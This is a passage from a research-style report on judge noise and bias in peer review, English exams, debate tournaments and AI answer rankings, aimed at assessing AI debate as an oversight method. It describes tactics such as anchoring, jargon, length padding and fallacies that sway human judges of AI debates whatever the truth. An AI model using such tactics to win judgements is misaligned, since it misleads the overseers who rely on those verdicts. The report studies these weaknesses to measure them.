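No conference appears to have repeated the full experiment since 2021, but *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates how often committees would disagree at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, using its public review scores from 2017 to 2025. In a simulation with two reviewers per committee, the committees disagreed on 23% to 30% of papers. As a check, the paper also took 18,740 submissions with at least four reviews and randomly split the real reviewers into two pairs, which stood in for two committees. These pairs were part of the same review process, so they may have influenced each other, which separate committees could not do.

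### Peer review at journals

The NeurIPS results are not unusually bad. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journal reviewing, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability was 0.34, compared with 0.46 for a single NeurIPS reviewer. The average kappa was 0.17. If two reviewers each recommended half of all manuscripts, a kappa of 0.17 would mean that they agreed on 58.5% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

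Some researchers object that kappa understates how well reviewers agree. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, compares kappa with another measure and recommends the other measure. Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90% of manuscripts and give the same verdict on 85% of all manuscripts. They would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.17.

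A journal editor who wants to know how often a second reviewer would change the recommendation may reasonably care more about the 85% agreement rate. The low kappa is more informative for training an AI system, because reviewers who accept nearly everything do little to separate good work from bad. The choice of measure matters less in AI debate when the two sides are evenly matched, because chance agreement is then close to 50%.

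### Planted answers in England's exams

Peer review has no answer key, so the NeurIPS experiments could only compare one committee with another. England's exam boards can compare examiners with a standard, the definitive mark. The boards run GCSEs, which pupils usually take at 16, and AS and A levels, which they take at 17 and 18. The regulator, Ofqual, collects data from a routine check that the boards carry out during marking:

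1. Senior examiners select some real answers and agree on a definitive mark for each.
2. The marking software places these answers among an examiner's ordinary work at unannounced intervals. They typically make up about 5% of it.
3. The examiner marks each planted answer without knowing that it is a test.
4. The software compares the two marks. If they are close enough, the examiner carries on. If not, the board may offer guidance, retrain the examiner or stop the examiner from marking.

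In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million marks from summer 2017, nearly all for planted answers, to estimate how often candidates receive the definitive grade, which is the grade they would get if every answer received its definitive mark. For each question, they calculated the mean and variance of the differences between examiners' marks and the definitive mark. They added these up over all the questions in a qualification, assuming that errors on different questions are independent. They then calculated how often errors of that size would move a candidate across a grade boundary.

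Suppose the grade boundaries are 10 marks apart and the differences from the definitive mark have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4 marks. A candidate whose definitive mark is in the middle of a grade has a 79% chance of receiving that grade. A candidate exactly on the lower boundary has only about a 49% chance, because half the errors lead to the grade below. The average over all the marks within the grade is 68%. Halving the standard deviation would raise this to 84%, but so would setting the boundaries 20 marks apart, so the probability of receiving the definitive grade depends on the design of the exam as well as on the examiners.

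For whole qualifications, the probability ranged from 0.96 in mathematics to 0.52 in English language and literature. Sherwood, in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, reads 0.74 for economics and 0.56 for history from a chart by Rhead and colleagues, and *exam grades can never be accurate but they can be reliable* gives 0.65 for geography. Rhead and colleagues also estimated the probability for single exam papers:

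| Subject | Average for a single paper | Whole qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Economics | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Geography | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| History | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| English language and literature | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The probability is higher for a whole qualification because errors on different papers partly cancel out. In every qualification, candidates had at least a 95% chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it.

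### Why long answers receive less consistent marks

The subjects at the bottom of the table rely most on essays. A mathematics question usually has one correct answer, and the mark scheme sets out how many marks each step earns. An essay examiner may have to decide whether a pupil shows "clear knowledge" or "detailed knowledge" of the effects of an earthquake, an example from Ofqual's *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019). Experienced examiners can read the same essay with equal care and disagree about which it shows.

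Total marks also tend to be less reliable on papers with a few long answers than on papers with many short ones, because fewer errors cancel out. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in the first edition of *Marking consistency metrics*, found that the chance of an examiner giving exactly the definitive mark falls steeply as the number of marks available rises. But the standard deviation of the errors, as a share of the marks available, was roughly the same for short and long questions. Suppose it is 10% for every question and the errors are independent. On an 80-mark paper with forty 2-mark questions, each error has a standard deviation of 0.2 marks, so the standard deviation for the whole paper is 0.2 × √40, or about 1.3 marks. On an 80-mark paper with four 20-mark essays, it is 2 × √4, or 4 marks, which is about three times as large.

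Marking can be very consistent when questions are short, as in physics. In Rhead and colleagues' data for 2015, examiners matched the final mark on 95% of about 2.2 million planted physics answers and were one mark away on almost all the rest. Marks that were too high were about as common as marks that were too low. A debate verdict is more like an essay mark, because the judge makes one overall decision about a long text and has few separate errors to cancel out.

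Planted answers may make marking look more consistent than it is, because boards tend to choose answers with a fairly clear mark. In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues tested this by asking up to eight examiners to mark the same 100 scripts for each of 23 exam papers. They treated the marks of the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking the paper, as definitive. The other examiners' differences from those marks had a standard deviation of about 2% of the available marks in GCSE mathematics and between 10% and 15% in AS history. For papers that also had data from planted answers, the spread was on average just over a third larger than that data had indicated.

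The true level of disagreement in live marking is probably between the two estimates. The recruited examiners knew that their marks would not affect any pupil, so they may have taken less care. But Holmes and colleagues left out about two dozen examiners whose marking the principal examiner considered problematic, most of them in English, which made the remaining examiners look more consistent. Seniority made little difference. Team leaders' marks differed from the principal examiner's by an average of 6.6% of the available marks, and ordinary examiners' marks differed by 7.4%.

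The principal examiner's own judgement is also noisy. In one AS history paper, the differences between examiners' marks and the principal examiner's had a standard deviation of 14.8%, compared with only 10.2% for differences from the group's median mark. When the principal examiner's mark is treated as definitive, some of the other examiners' apparent error therefore comes from the principal examiner differing from the group.

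### Error or legitimate difference

Sherwood weighted the subject figures by the number of candidates and concluded that about one grade in four is wrong. Ofqual rejects this interpretation. In *11 things we know about marking*, it argues that if some examiners give an essay 7 marks and others give it 8, neither mark is necessarily wrong. Ofqual's *Response to Sunday Times story about A level grades* (2019) makes the same argument about grades, stating that more than one "could well be a legitimate reflection of a student's performance". Ofqual does not claim that every mark is acceptable, and it expects good mark schemes and training to narrow the range.

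Sherwood accepts that several marks can be legitimate but objects that a certificate shows only one grade. If a script could fairly receive 53, 54 or 55 marks and the grade boundary is at 55, the candidate's grade depends on which examiner marks it, whatever one calls the difference between examiners.

The published probability compares an examiner with the definitive mark, but Sherwood treats it as the chance that two examiners would agree. Two ordinary examiners would probably agree less often, because both make errors. In the example with boundaries 10 marks apart, an examiner gives the definitive grade 68% of the time, but two such examiners with independent errors would give the same grade about 57% of the time.

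The small number of successful challenges, which defenders of the system also cite, is weak evidence that examiners agree. Most candidates never ask for a review, and reviewers are not allowed to replace one legitimate mark with another. Curnock Cook notes in *How reliable are exam grades?* that reviews and corrections changed only 9,910 of 846,885 AS and A level grades in one year, or just over 1%. Among the grades challenged in summer 2025, 24.1% changed, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level*. That is not a general disagreement rate either, because schools tend to challenge grades that look wrong or fall just below a boundary.

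How far Ofqual's defence applies to AI debate depends on the question being judged. If two judges disagree about whether two drugs interact, one of them is wrong, but if they disagree about which of two essays or policy proposals is better, both verdicts may be defensible. In either case, the AI system receives inconsistent rewards for the same behaviour. The exam figures are therefore better evidence of how much noise judges add to a training signal than of how often they are wrong.

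### Ratings of debate speeches

Debate tournaments would be a closer match to AI debate, because their judges hear both sides and choose a winner. When a panel of three judges splits 2–1, two of the three pairs of judges disagree, so the disagreement rate between two judges is two thirds of the rate of split decisions. If 30% of panels split, two judges from the same panel disagree 20% of the time.

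Ratings of single speeches provide less direct evidence. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) used 631 opening speeches that IBM researchers had collected to evaluate Project Debater, a computer system that debates people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automated systems of varying quality produced the rest, some by combining arguments written by people. Fifteen experienced raters read each speech, which averaged about 600 words, and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side.

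Sternlicht and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which treats scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. The average kappa was no higher than about 0.4 for pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches. The estimate is uncertain because even those pairs had few speeches in common.

The raters were not tournament judges. They read transcripts, saw no reply from an opponent and did not choose a winner, so their ratings cannot show how often tournament panels split or how closely tournament judges' speaker scores match. The speeches also ranged in quality from those of expert debaters to text by GPT-2, an early language model whose writing often drifts off topic, and raters agree more easily when the differences are that large.

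The same applies to every reliability figure, because reliability measures the variation between cases relative to the judges' noise. If the variance in quality among the NeurIPS papers had been 0.64 instead of 1.28, the reliability of a single reviewer would have fallen from 0.46 to 0.30, even with equally noisy reviewers. In AI debate, the debaters are often equally skilled copies of one model. The honest side's main advantage is then that the truth is easier to defend, and where that advantage is small, noise will decide more of the verdicts.

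### Comparing the three settings

The figures from peer review, exams and debate speeches are on different scales, so a lower percentage doesn't always mean less reliable judging. The NeurIPS committees in 2014 agreed on 74% of papers, while history candidates have a 56% chance of receiving the definitive grade, but the committees chose between two outcomes and A levels have seven, including a fail. If all seven were equally common, random guessing would be right 14% of the time, and 56% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.49, compared with 0.33 for the committees. This comparison is still not quite fair, because the committees were compared with each other and the examiners with an agreed standard.

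| Setting | Who is compared | Measure | Result | Perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Two NeurIPS committees, 2014 and 2021 | Share of papers with different decisions | 26% and 23% | 0% |
| Peer review | Two NeurIPS committees, 2014 and 2021 | Kappa | 0.33 and 0.34 | 1 |
| Peer review | Journal reviewers, average of 48 studies | Reliability | 0.34 | 1 |
| Peer review | Journal reviewers, average of 48 studies | Kappa | 0.17 | 1 |
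| Exams | Examiners and the definitive mark, whole qualification | Probability of the definitive grade | 0.52 to 0.96 | 1 |
| Exams | Examiners and the principal examiner, single paper | Standard deviation of differences, as a share of available marks | 2% to 16% | 0% |
| Debate speeches | Two raters of the same transcript | Weighted kappa | About 0.4 at most | 1 |

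## Bias from who is speaking and which side they argue

Disagreement between judges measures noise, but it cannot reveal a preference they all share. To find bias, researchers look for a gap in results that would not exist if judging were fair. Debate tournaments allow this because organisers usually decide by draw or by rule which side each team argues and who judges it. When organisers draw the sides at random, strong teams are equally likely to argue for or against the motion (the statement under debate), so each side should win about half the time. When they draw the judges at random, male and female judges see similar speakers, so any difference in their scores comes from the judges.

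Speakers who are women, come from Europe or attend a famous university may differ from other speakers in experience or skill, because these traits are not randomly assigned. A gap between the groups' scores therefore does not prove bias. Randomly allocating judges can reveal whether some judges are more biased than others, but not a bias they all share, such as every judge taking a point off every woman's score. The only sure way to detect a shared bias is to change the speaker's identity while keeping the words the same.

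### Gender

Pierson analysed 35,062 speaker scores from 14 university championships, 13 of them European, in *Men Outspeak Women* (Monash Debating Review, 2013). Men scored on average 1.2 points more per round than women, on a scale that runs up to 100. A gap that size in so many scores is almost certainly not due to chance. The gap between partners in mixed teams was only 0.2 points.

Experience explains part of the 1.2-point gap between men and women. Men had attended more previous championships, and each one was associated with about 1.8 extra points per round. But the average difference in attendance was less than the two thirds of a championship needed to explain the whole gap, and much of it remained unexplained. Attendance at one annual event is a crude measure of practice, and Pierson notes that better data might show that experience explains more of the gap.

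For two championships in 2013, Pierson also knew which judge had given each score, and compared it with the scores other judges gave the same speaker. After a correction for the number of judges tested, no individual judge showed a statistically significant preference for men or women. Without that correction, 20% of judges at one championship and 17% at the other showed a preference at the usual 5% threshold, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Among the 17 judges who worked at both events, those who favoured men more at one also tended to do so at the other, so some judges do respond consistently to a speaker's gender. Because the test compares judges with each other, it can show that their preferences differ, which is a form of noise, but not whether the average judge favours men.

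Kryger's *Gender Bias in Competitive High School Debate*, from an earlier issue of Monash Debating Review, had the advantage of randomly allocated judges. At a tournament at Yale University, 42 judges scored 162 high-school students in the first round, on a scale from 23 to 27.5. In the second round, first-round winners debated each other before the more experienced judges, and losers debated each other before the less experienced ones.

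| Average score | Women, female judge | Women, male judge | Men, female judge | Men, male judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 25.06 | 25.32 | 25.02 | 25.27 |
| Round 2, earlier winners | 25.38 | 25.00 | 25.21 | 25.20 |
| Round 2, earlier losers | 24.60 | 25.50 | 24.58 | 25.20 |

In the first round, male judges gave both sexes about a quarter of a point more than female judges did, so they were more lenient but favored neither sex. Among the earlier losers, Kryger estimated that a woman with a year's experience gained 1.03 points from having a male judge, while a man gained nothing. The contrast is weaker in the raw averages, where men in that group also scored 0.62 points higher with male judges. Chance is a plausible explanation, because only one of the three groups showed a significant result and the pattern was reversed among the earlier winners.

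In AI debate, wins matter more than points because wins determine the reward. In Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate*, Tartakovsky (2016) studied 89 American tournaments in a one-against-one format. Men won preliminary debates 3.7 percentage points more often than women. The gap was 5.7 points in the first two rounds, when opponents are drawn at random, and about half that in later rounds, when tournaments pair debaters with similar records. Pairing by record hides part of any gap, whatever its cause, because debaters who lose early then meet weaker opponents. After controls for factors such as school and year of graduation, a gap of 2.5 to 3 points remained in the first two rounds. Tartakovsky also compared individual women's results across debates and found that they did no better with female judges.

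Trice's (2001) thesis, *Differences in Success and Participation Rates Based on Sex in Academic Debate*, reported a larger gap in American college policy debate, in which teams of two argue about government policy. Across 2,900 individual results from 12 tournaments between 1996 and 2000, men won 53.7% of their debates and women 46.3%. These percentages are not quite consistent. Every win is someone else's loss and there were three men for every woman, so if women won 46.3%, men should have won about 51%.

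Trice tried to control for talent by comparing debaters who had the same speaker points and the same result in one evenly matched debate. Men still won about a third of a debate more than women out of eight, and having a male partner added about the same amount. But a judge decided both the points and the result, so if judges underrate women, this control removes some of the bias from the estimate. If points measure skill imprecisely, some real differences in skill also remain. Trice attributed 9% of the variation in records to the speaker's sex, but this misreads a standardised coefficient of 0.09, which corresponds to about 1%. The judge's sex made no difference to the debaters' records, but that test was weak because each record covered eight debates and Trice compared it with the sex of the judge in only one.

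Henson and Dorasil (2014), in *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate*, controlled for skill by looking at who beat whom. If A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C, and a different result suggests that something other than skill mattered. They found no bias by sex in results from 2004 to 2009 at the Tournament of Champions, an American high-school championship.

None of these studies changed a speaker's gender while keeping the performance the same. Matthews came closer by showing college judges videos of an actor disagreeing with a verdict after a fictional debate, varying the actor's sex and the aggressiveness of the language. Judges perceived women as significantly more verbally aggressive than men. This is evidence that judges share a bias in their impressions of a speaker after a debate, but it does not show that those impressions change verdicts.

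### Region, school and language

In the knockout rounds of the world university championships, four teams debate in front of a panel and two advance. Falkenstien's *Rooting for the Home Team*, in Monash Debating Review, compared results with the judges' home regions at the championships in Berlin and Manila. In rooms where one team had at least two judges from its region and another had none, the team with judges from its region advanced 64% of the time and the team without them 20%. The comparison covers only 50 teams, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

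Judges voting for their compatriots would not explain the whole pattern. In 26 match-ups in Berlin, one team had two experienced judges from its region and its opponent had one, yet the teams with two judges and the teams with one each advanced exactly half the time. Falkenstien suggests that judges find familiar styles and arguments more persuasive, and that a team suffers most when no judge on the panel will argue for it.

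The organisers chose the panels, so stronger teams may have been more likely to get judges from their own region. Falkenstien checked this with a model that included each team's region and its ranking before the knockout rounds. Only having an experienced judge from the team's region predicted the result. Henson and Dorasil also found regional bias at a different tournament, using their own control for quality, so differences in skill probably do not explain the whole effect.

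A university's reputation may also help its teams win. Veel, writing in the same issue of Monash Debating Review as Kryger, analysed 188 debates at a McGill University tournament. Teams from four schools with strong reputations were 17 to 27 percentage points more likely to beat a team from elsewhere than their speaker scores in other rounds would predict. The advantage was clear only when the team proposing the motion was one of the better teams. Veel suggests that judges give well-known schools the benefit of the doubt in close debates. But a few rounds of scores measure skill imprecisely, and Veel chose the schools partly for their past success, so some of the apparent reputation effect may be skill that the scores didn't capture.

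The evidence on racial and religious discrimination comes mostly from debaters' own reports. Buckley and Tedja surveyed 1,022 debaters for Monash Debating Review, and 33% said they had experienced discrimination based on race, religion, nationality or language, as did 40% of those who spoke English as a second language. Respondents thought language mattered more than race or nationality, though a sizeable minority worried about the treatment of religious debaters, especially Muslims. Half agreed that judges tended to favour Western examples. The survey spread through Facebook under the title "Experiences of discrimination in debating", which probably attracted people with something to report. It asked about jokes and social exclusion as well as judging, so the 33% doesn't measure how many debaters lost because of discrimination.

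After correcting for how teams are paired, the statistical analysis in *Punished for Doing Well* found essentially no sign that speaker scores penalise second-language teams more than wins do. Pairing teams with similar records gives weaker teams more wins than they would earn against random opponents, so their speaker scores look unfairly low for the number of debates they won. But the same judges decide both the scores and the wins, so the analysis would not detect a prejudice that lowered both equally.

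### The same paper with a different name

Peer review provides the experiments that tournaments lack, because researchers can hide or change an author's name without altering the paper. In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) assigned four reviewers to each paper submitted to a computer science conference and let only two of them see who the authors were.

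Tomkins and colleagues found that reviewers who saw authors' names had higher odds of recommending papers by famous authors (1.63 times as high), from top universities (1.58 times) and from top companies (2.10 times) than reviewers who did not. If a reviewer who cannot see the names has a 25% chance of recommending a paper (odds of one to three), a factor of 1.63 raises that chance to 35% and a factor of 2.10 raises it to 41%. They did not find a statistically significant effect of the author's gender in their own data. Reviewers who saw the names also volunteered for different papers, so differences in who reviewed what may explain some of the results.

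Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem in *Nobel and novice* by using a single finance paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. Reviewers agreed to review the paper before they knew who wrote it, and then saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Of those who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

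Every reviewer read the same text, so the name must have caused the 42-point difference, apart from chance. A well-known author's record could be a sensible reason to trust results that a reviewer cannot check, but it does not improve the argument. The experiment shows that prestige can have a large effect, but it does not show how large the effect usually is, because it used only one paper and one very famous author.

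### Side and position

In the debates at McGill, the government side, which proposes the motion, won 43.6% and the opposition won 56.4%. Veel concluded that there was no bias towards the opposition after controlling for skill and for an optional format that most government teams chose. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the estimate describes government teams that did not choose that format. With controls only for skill, a government team facing an equally strong opponent still had about a 44% chance of winning. The difference from 50% could be chance, but 188 debates are too few to rule out a real disadvantage. Henson and Dorasil did find a side bias at the Tournament of Champions.

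The motion may also cause a gap between the sides, if it gives one side better arguments. Some tournaments therefore publish results for each motion. In the four-team format, the best team in a debate gets three points and the worst gets none, so the average is 1.5. *Motion Statistics* lists 40 debates on one motion at a 2020 tournament, in which government teams averaged 1.39 points and opposition teams 1.61. If the teams had been ranked at random, a gap at least that large would have occurred more than a quarter of the time.

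The gaps were larger on debate.org, a website for written debates. The side against the motion won 63.1% of three-round debates and 62.1% of five-round debates, according to *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024). The paper suggests that this side benefited from often speaking last. But sides were not randomly assigned, so the gap may also reflect stronger debaters preferring to argue against other people's motions.

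### The judge's opinion of the motion

Tournament judges are supposed to ignore their own opinion of the motion. *The Objectivity of Debate Judges* (Scott, 1954) tested whether they do by asking 44 college coaches which side they favoured before they judged at a University of Nebraska tournament. The coaches gave 158 decisions and 632 ratings of individual speakers. Scott found no significant effect of their opinions on either, even when comparing those who strongly supported the motion with those who strongly opposed it.

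The sample was too small to detect a modest bias. If half the decisions had come from judges who supported the motion and half from judges who opposed it, the two groups would have needed to differ by about 16 percentage points in how often they voted for the motion to reach statistical significance. Some judges were undecided, so the real threshold was higher. The judges were also coaches who prepared students to argue both sides, which may have made them better than most people at setting their opinions aside.

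Gantt (2005), in *The "dirty slate"*, reached the opposite conclusion about parliamentary debate, finding signs of political bias in both tournament results and a survey of perceived bias. The amount of bias may also depend on the subject. In an essay on conservative arguments in debating, McKaiser argues that judges are less biased on economic motions than on moral and social ones because economic policy provokes less emotion. McKaiser offers no data, but such a difference could help explain why studies of different motions disagree.

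### Anonymous copies of one model

Most biases about who is speaking are unlikely to have much effect when two copies of one AI model debate in writing under neutral labels, because the judge sees no gender, nationality, university or famous name. If the judge prefers one label, the copies can swap answers and debate again, so that the preference helps each answer once. Speaking order still matters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that the second debater won more often whichever models competed.

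Even with the names removed, the text could still produce some group effects. If Falkenstien is right that judges favour familiar styles, a debater could gain by writing like the judge's own community. A debater could also claim to be an expert or use the vocabulary of a prestigious profession, and the judge might respond as Huber and colleagues' reviewers did to Smith's name. However, both copies can use these cues.

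The judge's opinion on the question favours an answer rather than a debater. Having the copies swap answers does not help, because the advantage moves with the answer. Hiding the debaters' identities does not help either, because the judge must still know what the answers are.

In AI debate, unlike in a tournament, the judge has to decide what is true, so using prior knowledge is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose a judge starts 80% confident in answer A, and the debate provides evidence that favours B by three to one. If the judge's initial confidence was justified, the odds for A fall from four to one to four to three, so A is still the better choice, with a 57% chance of being right. If the initial opinion was no better than a guess, B has a 75% chance of being right, and a judge who stays with A is biased. Some judges in AI debate experiments appear to hold on to unjustified opinions.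 In Carro and colleagues' experiment, judges who began with a false belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate.

Being aware of a bias may not protect a judge from it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, only 13 judges mentioned any bias, and some of them named one of their own. Eight of the 13 still sided with the debater whose arguments the researchers had designed to exploit a bias, a rate similar to that of the other judges.

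## Bias from speaking order, length and wording

Two anonymous copies of the same AI model can still differ in speaking order, length and wording, none of which makes an answer true. A 2026 experiment measured how much these differences influence human judges in AI debates, and research on exams, peer review and public votes on AI answers provides further evidence.

### Altered debates about detective stories

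In the experiment, described in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 online participants each judged one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers of the story had suspected most. Judges saw the debate but not the story, and earned an extra $0.50 for a correct verdict. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

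They used four original debates, one per story, and 64 altered versions. In each altered version, one debater's style targeted a particular weakness in judges:

- anchoring, or giving too much weight to information that came early
- overlooking fallacies
- trusting an argument more because it contains jargon
- trusting an argument more because it is long

The opponent's text stayed the same, as did both opening speeches.

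The researchers altered the right side in half of these versions and the wrong side in the other half. If they had altered only the right side, a rise in accuracy could have meant that the new style swayed judges or that it helped them understand the evidence. A style that persuades regardless of the truth should raise accuracy when the right side uses it and lower accuracy when the wrong side does. For example, judges might identify the culprit 60% of the time in the original debates, 70% when the right side uses jargon and 50% when the wrong side does. Average accuracy in the altered debates would still be 60%, even though jargon shifted verdicts by 10 points toward whichever side used it.

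On average, the alterations shifted verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

| Altered side | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |
| Neither (original debates) | 72 | 70.8% |

The gap between the first two rows is 17.2 points, twice the reported shift, so moving an alteration from one debater to the other would change about one verdict in six.

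Judges chose the first speaker more often in the original debates than when the first speaker's text was altered. Compared with the originals, then, the alterations helped only the second speaker. But the 70.8% figure comes from just 72 judges, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way.

The estimated shift was 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of these shifts was statistically significant on its own, because only 72 to 76 people judged each type. The researchers found no evidence that the four effects differed. The longer versions contained an extra relevant reason, so part of the 11.1 points may have been a sensible response to more evidence.

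### Few judges noticed

After judges gave their verdicts, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed any biased arguing. Of those who had read an altered debate, 55% said yes, but so did 49% of those who had read an original one. Only 30% correctly named the altered side, and 11% named the type of alteration.

Judges who correctly named the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the style may have made them less swayed by it. But because the question came after the verdict, judges who had already rejected a debater may have been readier to call that debater biased. Judges who named the altered side were also about as accurate as the others (52% compared with 51%). This is not surprising, because the altered side was right about half the time, so distrusting its style would not help a judge work out who committed the crime.

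Judges who said they were familiar with the tactic in their debate sided with the altered debater as often as those who were not. Judges who gave physical evidence as their main reason were no more resistant, siding with the altered debater 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who explained their verdict in an altered debate.

### How far the result applies

The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of an average attempt at persuasion, because the researchers first tested each altered debate on six AI judges. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one judge towards the altered side and none away from it. Training debaters to win also selects for whatever wins, so the screened debates may still resemble those of trained debaters.

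The human judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, barely better than guessing, and people with little evidence may be easier to sway. The alterations changed the odds of a verdict by a factor of about 1.44. If a wrong debater could reduce the odds of a right verdict by the same factor in Khan and colleagues' debates, where judges could rely on verified quotations, accuracy would fall from 88% to about 84%. This assumes the effect carries over from detective fiction to a setting with better evidence, which nobody has tested.

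Only one debater in each debate had an altered style, whereas two copies of one model could both use it, which would cancel some of the advantage. The four stories are a small sample, and the confidence interval does not account for how results might vary with other stories. The researchers excluded 29 people for reading too fast, using a speed limit not in the preregistered plan.

### Speaking order

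Judges in the same experiment were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the original debates, the gap was larger, at 75% and 32%.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of speaking order from that of the story, because the true side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the first pair of stories, and 51% and 29% on the second. This looks like a strong preference for the first speaker, but the second pair may have been harder, especially as the researchers had chosen innocent suspects who looked guilty. Running each story in both orders would separate the two effects.

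By contrast, the second debater won more often in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, and on debate.org the side that often spoke last had the advantage. The direction of the bias may depend on the format, because a first speaker can shape how the judge sees the case, while a last speaker can answer without facing a reply.

People who compare two AI answers side by side show no consistent preference for one position either. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The first model won 49.94% of the time, which is indistinguishable from half. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social skills in AI models, people chose the second option slightly more often than the first (43.6% to 39.2%). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports a bias towards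 the left-hand answer in votes from comparisons that Arena inserted into ordinary chats.

*A review of literature on marking reliability research* (Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2013) reports that examiners may give an answer a lower mark if the answers just before it were especially good, and a higher one if they were poor. A judge who reads many AI debates in a row might be affected in the same way. Presenting cases in random order stops this effect from consistently favouring the same side, but does not remove it.

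### Longer reviews without new content

The longer detective arguments also contained an extra reason, so they don't isolate the effect of length, but an experiment on peer review does. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) studied whether researchers can judge the quality of reviews. They padded ten reviews of NeurIPS 2022 submissions with repetition and filler, increasing the average length from 268 to 755 words. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review.

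The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, and the originals averaged 3.73. If one person rated the padded version of a review and another rated the original, the padded version would get the higher score 64% of the time, counting ties as half. Padding most increased ratings of whether the review covered everything it should, adding 0.83 points on a five-point scale even though the padding covered nothing new. The effect was smaller among the senior researchers who oversee other reviewers (0.39 points overall, compared with 0.58 among the other raters), but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

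Padding added 0.56 points to a review's score, enough to lift an average review above about three quarters of the others. This comparison is based on the score model, which Goldberg and colleagues also fitted to thousands of ratings of ordinary reviews. They estimated a variance in quality of 0.58, or a standard deviation of 0.76 points.

The raters knew they were in a study and that their scores had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than usual. They also had not reviewed the papers themselves, and no opponent pointed out the padding, as one might in a debate.

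### Length and appearance in essay marking

Longer essays also tend to get higher marks. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) cite a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and score. They examined trained raters' scores for 2,389 English essays by secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland. Measures of the students' English, together with factors such as gender and general ability, accounted for 38% of the variation in scores. Adding word count raised this to 62%.

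The additional 24 points are not necessarily bias, because the measures of the students' English may have missed skills that help someone write a long, well-developed essay in 30 minutes. Fleckenstein and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment with 84 trainee teachers, using essays selected so that length was unrelated to the trained raters' scores. The trainees marked long essays lower than short ones, with averages of 2.70 and 3.11. The difference was largest for weak essays.

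This result could mean that the trainees undervalued length, perhaps because a longer essay in a foreign language contains more mistakes. It could also mean that the trained raters overvalued length, in which case a long essay with a score of 2 would be worse than a short one with the same score, and the trainees would have been right to mark it lower. Without a standard that is independent of human marking, the experiment cannot show which group was biased, but it does show that groups of judges can respond to length in opposite ways. Experience doesn't necessarily prevent the usual bias either, since two earlier studies found that length correlated slightly more strongly with scores among experienced raters than among novices.

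Features even less related to content also affect marks. Fleckenstein and colleagues describe one study in which handwriting influenced grades, and another in which trainee teachers marked essays down for spelling, punctuation and grammar errors although they had been told to grade only the content. In a third, good essays with more language errors received lower scores even on criteria that covered only content.

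The halo effect occurs when a judge's impression of one quality affects their rating of another. Tisi and colleagues describe a version in which a candidate's answer to one question influences the mark for an unrelated question. Exam boards can prevent this by sending each answer to a different examiner. It is harder to prevent in a debate, because the judge must weigh a debater's claims together, and a fluent passage may make a weak claim elsewhere seem stronger.

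A welcome conclusion can have a similar effect. Goldberg and colleagues compared how authors rated favourable and unfavourable reviews of their own papers, matching reviews of similar length that other people had rated about equally. Authors rated reviews recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale than those recommending rejection. They also considered the favourable reviews better supported and more constructive.

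### Style in public rankings of AI models

AI debates are typed, so the concern is formatting rather than handwriting. The largest body of evidence comes from websites that rank AI models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *compar:IA* (2026), written by the operators of one such site, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully, and that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win even when the information is about equally good.

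Several rankings now correct for style. In 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the ranking Chatbot Arena, announced a correction that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain. The usual method estimates a strength for each AI model and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. The correction adds a term for style:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + (style weight × style difference)

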